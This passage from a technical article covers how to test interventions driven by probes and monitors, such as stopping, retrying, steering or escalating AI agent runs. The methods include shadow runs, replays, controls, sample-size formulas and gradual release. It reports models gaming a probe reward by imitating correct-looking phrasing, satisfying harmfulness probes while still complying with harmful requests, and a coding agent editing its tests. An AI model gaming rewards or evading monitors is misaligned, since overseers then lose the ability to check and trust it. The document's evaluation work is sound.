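Letting a random share of the flagged runs continue solves this problem. At 10%, 44 runs would continue each week, and about 12 of them would succeed before the update and about 28 after it. Multiplying by ten gives estimates of 120 and 280 successes if all the flagged runs continued. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 16% to 42% with 12 successes out of 44, and 49% to 76% with 28. These intervals don't overlap, so one week would be enough to notice this change, though a smaller one would take longer.

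The drawback is that, before the update, about 32 released runs a week continue to the end and fail. Engineers have to randomly choose which runs to release, because a sample of the runs that look promising would not represent the rest. Where a failed run could do real damage, they can let the released runs continue in a copy of the environment or under supervision.

Interventions differ in how much they hide what the model would have done without them. Escalation and retries preserve the first answer, so evaluators can still grade it. Steering replaces the answer the model would have given, so evaluators have to leave a random share of flagged cases unsteered to find out what the model would have answered. Interrupting an agent also hides how the run would have gone without the interruption.

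### When doing harm makes a predictor look better

Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome, and therefore how accurate the prediction appears. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" for cases where predictions influence the outcomes they predict. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, by van Amsterdam and colleagues, discusses a worrying version of this problem in medicine.

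In an invented example, a hospital's model labels 100 of 200 patients as high-risk. With treatment, 60 of the high-risk patients would die, and so would 20 of the low-risk patients. The doctors decide that treatment is futile for the high-risk group and withhold it, and 90 of that group die. This causes 30 more deaths, but the model's AUROC rises from 0.71 to 0.85 because a larger share of the patients it labelled high-risk died.

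A helpful intervention can instead lower the signal's measured AUROC. In the agent example above, the trigger has an AUROC of 0.80 when nobody acts on it. If the system retried the flagged runs rather than stopping them, and this turned half of the flagged failures into successes without making any successful run fail, the success rate would rise from 60% to 76%, but the AUROC measured on the final outcomes would fall to 0.65.

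The probe's calibration after launch doesn't show whether intervening helped, either. If the mix of cases is unchanged and the probe remains perfectly calibrated, cases with any given score go wrong as often as they did before anyone intervened, so intervening has made no difference on average. If calibration changes, the cause could be the intervention, which may have helped or harmed, or one of the other shifts described above.

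Refitting the model on the new data doesn't solve this. At the hospital, refitting would raise the untreated patients' predicted risk from 60% to 90%. The new prediction would be accurate, but it would seem to confirm that treating them is futile. Perdomo and colleagues studied when repeated refitting settles on a stable model. A stable model predicts well under the conditions its own use creates, but those conditions may still be bad.

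### Rewarding the model for a good score

Using the probe's score as a training reward puts far more pressure on the signal than using it as a trigger. Training changes the model in whatever way raises the score, whether or not its answers improve. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has called training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique", because it may teach a model to evade the tools people rely on to check it.

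Yeung and Ramaswamy used one probe for three purposes on their Countdown model:

| Use of the probe | Result |
|---|---|
| Choose the best of 16 answers | Accuracy rose from 54.9% to 67.0% |
| Steer along the probe's direction | −7.2, +2.1 and −3.1 points compared with random directions, at three strengths |
| Serve as the only training reward | Accuracy fell from 57.2% to 32.1% during training |

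The 12.1-point gain from selection is measured against a single answer, not a majority vote. When the probe was used as a reward, its average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 while accuracy fell by 25 points. On separate problems, the share of first answers that were right fell more, from 55.0% to 23.6%. In a second run, which started from the model before its reinforcement learning, that share fell from 29.0% to 7.3%.

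The model had learned to imitate the style of a good solution. In the original data, correct solutions used phrases such as "let me" and "step by step" more often than incorrect ones, and the probe had evidently learned this association. By the end of the second run, every solution contained at least three such phrases, compared with 15% of solutions from the model trained with the exact checker. The correlation between these phrases and correctness had fallen from 0.32 to 0.03. For example, when asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, the model answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84.

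Yeung and Ramaswamy also report that steering along the probe's direction, which had no clear effect at first, gave some control over accuracy after this training. The evidence is thin. On about 97 partial solutions, accuracy was 25.3% with steering along the probe's direction, 23.7% without steering and 17.0% with steering along a random direction. Most of the gap between the two directions comes from the random direction lowering accuracy, and a gap of this size could easily be chance.

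The project has not been peer reviewed, and the reward experiment used only the model with half a billion parameters. Multiplying the probe's score by the exact checker's score prevented the collapse, because wrong answers then received almost no reward. But this requires a checker, and having one reduces the need for the probe.

Larger studies show that the outcome depends on the design. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained models to satisfy probes for harmfulness and dishonesty. When the probes stayed fixed, the models soon satisfied the harmfulness probes completely but still complied with harmful requests. When the researchers kept refitting the probes as the models changed, behaviour improved. Qwen3-14B's honesty score on 100 questions that put pressure on it to lie rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe,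 and it kept its general abilities. These gains may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers used the same 100 questions to choose the best stage of training.

After this training, a fixed probe would have missed dishonesty, but newly fitted probes could still detect it, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. The results for harmfulness were less clear-cut. The models almost never refused outright, and many of their responses were garbled or changed the subject. When asked how to make a bomb, one model explained that a "bomb" dish is a delicious one and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. The training used the probes to specify what to avoid, without specifying what a good answer would be.

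*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, comes closest to studying correctness signals. Its system uses probes on Gemma 3 12B to find factual claims that are probably false, then prompts the model to keep, retract or correct each one. Other probes score the repair, and that score forms part of the reward. The whole system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, measured using Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search.

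Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself. Another 13 came from repairing false claims, and 35 came from placing the repairs in the text, which made the model's later writing more accurate. An untrained Gemma with the same monitoring and repairs in the text did about as well as the trained model with its repairs kept separate, which reduced hallucinations by 31%. The result is stronger evidence for using probes to trigger repairs than for using them as rewards. The same Gemini model also supplied the labels for the probes, so any systematic mistakes it makes would affect both the training and the evaluation.

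Still, the reward did not cause a collapse like the one in the Countdown project. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it had not simply become vaguer. The reward probes read the activations of a fixed copy of the original model as it processed the new text, so the model in training could raise its score only by writing different text, not by changing its own activations. This safeguard would not have stopped the exploit in the Countdown project, where the text itself was misleading, but Prasad and colleagues also rewarded the model for staying legible and on topic. They trained for 360 steps and acknowledge that further training might teach the model to evade the probes.

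## Tests that could justify an intervention

A team can test an intervention in stages, starting where mistakes would do the least harm. It can first run the trigger without acting on it, then replay tasks with and without the action, randomise the action on live cases, release it gradually, and audit it afterwards. Each stage can reveal problems that did not show up in earlier ones.

### Running the trigger silently

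In a silent run, or shadow mode, the software applies the trigger to live traffic and records each alarm but does not act on it. The team learns how often the trigger fires on real cases, how many alarms reviewers would have to handle, and what the monitoring costs.

Anthropic ran a monitor this way for a month from December 2025, on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The monitor is meant to block harmful requests rather than wrong answers, but it uses a familiar cascade design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a linear probe that checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The probe flagged about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. Refusing everything the probe flagged would have led to about 110 times as many refusals.

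An alarm that comes too late to change anything shouldn't count. *Learn then Bet* (2026) tests a monitor that stops agent runs, and counts a stop only if it prevents at least one further call to the agent's model. Five alarms on the training runs came after the last call, so they didn't count.

A trigger that never fires is harder to interpret. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a monitor for output that reads well but hides an internal error. Wu, an independent researcher, built it for a single agent system. Before looking at the silent data, Wu wrote down three conditions for switching the monitor on: no unresolved pattern of false alarms, almost no overhead on quiet days, and either a confirmed correct alarm or no alarms at all.

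Wu ran the monitor silently for 26 days. It raised no alarms, so Wu switched it on, and it raised none in the 12 live days on record. With no alarms to count, Wu reports the share of correct alarms as undefined. Perhaps there were no errors, or perhaps the monitor missed them. In an offline test, it had caught all six errors of the kinds Wu designed it for but none of four new kinds. A team can plant known errors in a silent run to find out which explanation is more likely.

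The team should also check that the switch works. Wu found that the monitor never loaded the file containing its on/off setting, so it would have raised no alarms after the launch. On the first live day, another fault kept alarms from affecting the system's quality scores, although the reports were labelled as if they did.

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) gives a further reason to start silently. It describes a gateway that limits how much a company's staff use AI models. A new limit also counts usage from earlier in the current period, so it can block people as soon as someone switches it on.

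### Replaying the same tasks

A silent run can't show what the intervention would do, so the team next replays tasks in a test environment, ideally from the exact state just before the action.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) studied 62 failed runs by agents that handle refunds, orders and stock for a simulated shop. For each run, another model chose one step and replaced the agent's action there. The agent then continued from that point five times. As a control, Canale and Soulis repeated the agent's original action at the same step and again let it continue five times.

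The control is necessary because restarting alone rescues some runs. Repeating the original action at a randomly chosen step led to success in 27.7% of the continuations, although every run had failed the first time. The control also has to use the same step as the intervention. At the steps the best model chose, repeating the original action succeeded only about 4.5% of the time, compared with 55.8% for the replacement action.

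In one run, a model replaced a refund with a different one. All five continuations from the new refund failed, but three of the five from the original succeeded, so the replacement did harm. Without the continuations from the original as a control, the replacement would have looked like a repair that made no difference.

Choosing an action in hindsight can make a monitor look better than it is. GPT-6.1 Sol's replacements gained 45.2 points when it could read the whole failed run, but 30.6 when it had to choose during the run, without access to the outcome. A replay should therefore give the trigger only the information it would have during a live run.

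False alarms did almost no harm in this study. Five models supervised 25 runs that were heading for success, and intervened 17 times in total without lowering the average success rate. However, Canale and Soulis included only successes that the agent repeated at least 80% of the time after a restart. This excluded fragile successes, which an interruption is most likely to break.

Replays can predict averages even when they don't predict individual cases. When Dong and colleagues ran their early-exit rule on a live server, the version with 14 checkpoints stopped at the predicted point in only 53 to 58% of requests, because the model wrote new reasoning each time. But the share of questions stopped early was within 5 percentage points of the prediction.

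### Choosing the controls

An intervention can do better than no action for reasons that have nothing to do with the probe, so the team needs several comparisons.

| Control | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| No action | Whether the intervention helps |
| The same action at random times | What the trigger's timing adds |
| For steering, a random vector of equal size | Whether the direction matters, or any disturbance would do |
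| A simple fixed rule, such as a limit on steps or tokens | Whether the probe is worth having |
| An oracle trigger, which fires only on cases that would fail | The most that better prediction could gain |

The random control has to fire as often as the real trigger, because one that fires too often would make almost any trigger look good by comparison. When Vasudev and colleagues rolled back a random 20% of steps, Qwen got 48.3% of the HotPotQA questions right, compared with 41.7% when they rolled back a random 50%.

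Run-to-run noise can inflate the oracle's measured benefit. If an agent has a 50% chance of success on every task, an oracle that fires on every task that failed in the plain run will seem to raise the success rate to 75%, even when the intervention does nothing. To avoid this, the team should use one set of plain runs to decide where the oracle fires and another as the baseline.

Tests of interventions that add text also need a placebo message. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), which tests agents on security tasks, gives some runs a message that should remove a suspected obstacle and others a placebo, with the same random seed for both. It also records whether each run reached the point of intervention and whether the message arrived, because a failed run is not evidence against a message it never received.

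Vasudev and colleagues tested something close to a placebo by removing the text from their warnings. Qwen got 52.0% right with these empty warnings, 49.7% with the text included and 57.0% with no intervention. A warning leaves the agent's action in place, so an empty one should have no effect. The 5-point gap between empty warnings and no intervention is probably due to chance or a side effect of the software.

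### How many tasks a comparison needs

Suppose a team runs n tasks both with and without the intervention. A task counts as +1 if only the intervention succeeds, −1 if only the plain version does, and 0 if the outcomes match. If the outcomes differ on a share q of the tasks and the net change is small, its 95% interval is about

± 1.96 × √(q / n)

If an intervention changes the outcomes of 20% of tasks, the 50-task pilot that Vasudev and colleagues recommend would contain about ten changed outcomes and have a margin of error of ±12 points. It could therefore detect a collapse like MiniMax's 26-point loss, but not a change of a few points. Even eight improvements among the ten changes would be weak evidence of a benefit, because a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

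To have an 80% chance of detecting a true change of size δ at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs about

n = 7.85 × q / δ²

tasks, where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². For a 3-point change with q at 20%, this is about 1,750 tasks.

| Share of tasks with different outcomes | To detect 5 points | To detect 3 points | To detect 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 310 | 870 | 7,850 |
| 20% | 630 | 1,750 | 15,700 |
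| 40% | 1,250 | 3,500 | 31,400 |

With repeated runs of each task, fewer different tasks are needed.

A test that finds no harm can still miss rare harm. If an intervention does harm in a share h of cases, the chance of seeing no harm in n cases is (1 − h)^n. When h is 5.8% and n is 50, this chance is 5%, so 50 cases without harm don't rule out a harm rate of nearly 6%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate after n cases without harm is 3/n. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 at that confidence level takes about 3,000 cases if none show harm, or about 4,750 if one does.

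Only cases where the harm could occur count towards n. Suppose an agent would solve 30 of 50 tasks without intervention, and the trigger flags 20% of those 30. Then only six runs can show whether a false alarm breaks a good run. Even if none of the six is harmed, the true rate of harm could be as high as 39%.

### Randomising the action on live cases

Real cases may differ from the replayed ones. In a randomised trial, the software decides by chance, each time the trigger fires, whether to act. The two groups of flagged cases then differ only by chance and in what the software did. (Letting a random share of stopped runs continue, as described earlier, is a trial of this kind with unequal groups.)

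A live case usually gets only one of the two treatments, so the team can't compare outcomes on the same task and needs more cases. If 60% of cases succeed, detecting a 3-percentage-point change takes about 4,200 cases in each group.

Randomising only the flagged cases makes the trial much smaller, because the intervention never affects the other cases and including them would only add noise. If the trigger flags a fifth of all cases, an intervention that raises the overall success rate by 3 percentage points raises it by 15 points among the flagged cases. If 40% of flagged cases succeed without the intervention, detecting that gain takes about 335 flagged cases, which the team would get from about 1,700 cases in total.

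Researchers can randomise an intervention several times within a single agent run. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, flipped a virtual coin at every tool call to decide whether a stronger model reviewed the call or the agent carried it out unreviewed. The reviewer could approve the call, replace it or ask the customer for more information.

One randomised experiment used 2,280 runs of a small agent, GPT-5 nano, on simulated customer-service tasks to estimate what nine selective policies would achieve, such as reviewing only the calls that look up order details. The researchers then ran each policy 456 times to check the estimates. All nine policies raised the success rate in both the estimates and the direct runs, and for eight of them the direct result was within the estimate's 95% interval. A single randomised experiment can therefore help a team choose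 among many policies. But the estimates depend on a statistical model of how the effect varies, and nobody has yet checked the method on stronger agents with harder tasks.

The effect of one review also depends on whether the agent's later calls are reviewed, so adding up the effects of single reviews doesn't give the effect of a policy that makes all of them.

### Severe losses and harm to one group

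Suppose an intervention raises the success rate by 4 points for 90% of users and lowers it by 10 points for the rest, perhaps because they write in another language. The average gain is 2.6 points. A replay of 500 tasks in the same proportions would include only 50 from the smaller group, giving an interval of ±12 points for that group, so the team would have to sample it more heavily to detect the loss.

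Before the test, the team can set the largest loss it would accept for each group, and release the intervention only if every group's result rules out a larger loss. If the limit is 5 points, outcomes differ on 20% of tasks, and the intervention truly has no net effect on a group, the team needs about 500 paired tasks from that group for an 80% chance of passing. Because every group has to pass, testing more groups makes a harmless intervention more likely to fail without making it easier for an unsafe one to pass.

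Searching for a group that benefits from review is riskier. Sawarni and colleagues estimated the effects of review for 49 overlapping groups of tool calls in a simulated phone. For calls about time and calculations, the estimated gain was 1.8 points, but this was uncertain. For one tool in that group, it was 6.9 points, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 12.6. Even if review had no effect, two or three of 49 such intervals would exclude zero on average. They recommend testing promising groups in new trials, with the comparisons chosen in advance.

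Harm can also depend on timing. In another experiment, a coding agent received messages that encouraged it to edit the tests it was supposed to pass. The messages raised the rate of rule-breaking by 3.3 points after the first failed attempt and by 9.4 points after the fifth.

Severe losses need a separate limit, based on how much harm each one does. Suppose an intervention raises the success rate by 3 points but sometimes makes an agent delete a customer's records, which does as much harm as 1,000 solved tasks do good. In 100,000 cases, three such deletions would cancel the gain of 3,000 solved tasks, and ruling out that rate would take about 100,000 cases without a deletion. Few pilots are that large, so the team would have to prevent the loss another way, such as requiring a person to approve every deletion. Small losses, such as a needless question to the user, can be averaged with the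 gains.

### Releasing gradually

*From Conventional Multi-Vendor Failover to Adaptive API Routing* (2026) describes a gradual release of software that chooses between outside service providers. After a silent run, the engineers switched it on for one operation in one region before extending it. They limited how much traffic it could move and kept a way to return to the old routing.

A gradual release also needs a rule for when to stop. If the team runs an ordinary significance test every day and stops at the first p-value below 5%, it will stop far more than 5% of harmless releases. A sequential test avoids this by keeping a running score.

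Suppose the team will tolerate harm in 1% of cases and wants to detect a rate of 3%. It keeps a score that starts at 1. Each harmful case multiplies the score by 0.03/0.01, or 3, and each harmless case multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. The team stops the release if the score reaches 20. If the true rate is 1% or less, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often the team checks. Three harmful cases among the first 17 would stop the release, and so would five among the first 127. At a true rate of 3%, the team would stop after roughly 250 cases on average. *Learn then Bet* accumulates evidence in a similar way to decide when to stop a single agent run.

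This rule works only if the team can recognise harm in a single case. If harm shows up only as a lower success rate, the team has to keep a randomised comparison group during the release.

### Auditing after the release

After the full release, the team can keep a small random comparison group wherever that is safe. It should also repeat the replay tests whenever the model changes. *Beyond End-to-End Success* repeats them for one of its interventions, testing Gemini 3.7 Flash with the same task, seeds and messages it had used for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

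The monitor also needs auditing. Wu lists ten silent failures of the monitor during the study. In one, the monitor's automated tests wrote invented failures into the live records for about two months.

### Certified limits and randomised trials

The certified limits that Dong and colleagues use for early exit cap one defined loss with a stated confidence. They don't show whether the intervention is better than doing nothing or than some other rule, which a randomised trial can test.

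The guarantee held up well as long as new cases came from the same distribution as the calibration set. On test questions from the same benchmarks, the measured loss exceeded the limit in only 3.6% of the combinations that Dong and colleagues checked. When they replaced their exact statistical test with a cruder one, the learned rule's average saving fell from 22.7% to 0.9%, because hardly any useful threshold could pass.

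Steering or interrupting a model is harder to certify because the comparison needs two separate runs. If rerunning the model without intervening changes 10% of tasks from right to wrong, an intervention that does nothing would also exceed a 5% limit on such changes.

A randomised trial can handle this noise because it affects both groups equally. The trial measures the action's effect, including any benefit, and the probe doesn't have to be calibrated. But the outcome of one case must not depend on what happens to the others, and with escalation it can, when all the cases share the same reviewers. The result is also an average for the cases, model and version of the intervention tested, so it can go out of date, as a certificate can.

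### When a small test is enough

These tests take time, and the model keeps making errors in the meantime. A much smaller test may be enough if failures are common, the intervention uses few resources and can be reversed, and the fallback is known to be good.

Suppose an agent fails 18 of 20 flagged cases, and a person gets 16 of them right, correcting 15 of the agent's failures but getting one of its two successes wrong. If the person and the agent were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about once in 2,000 experiments. With 100 flagged cases a day, waiting another month for a larger trial would mean about 2,100 fewer right answers at these rates. A sample of 20 is too small to rule out rare severe harm, but the agent may cause such harm too, and a person who can say "I don't know" may well cause less.

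Wu similarly argues for switching on a monitor whose benefit is unproven, because changing one setting turns it off and because waiting indefinitely for a first correct alarm would also be a bias. This is reasonable for a monitor that only raises alarms. But if the intervention affects an agent that issues refunds, turning it off doesn't recover money the agent has already paid out.

An action can also look more reversible than it is. MiniMax-M2.1 did far worse with rollback, even though rollback restored the environment each time. A 50-task pilot would probably have revealed that loss, so a pilot is worth running even when the case for acting early is strong.

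A team can also measure the effect while acting early, by applying the action to a random half of the flagged cases from the first day. It then gets half of the benefit immediately and can stop as soon as the results turn bad.
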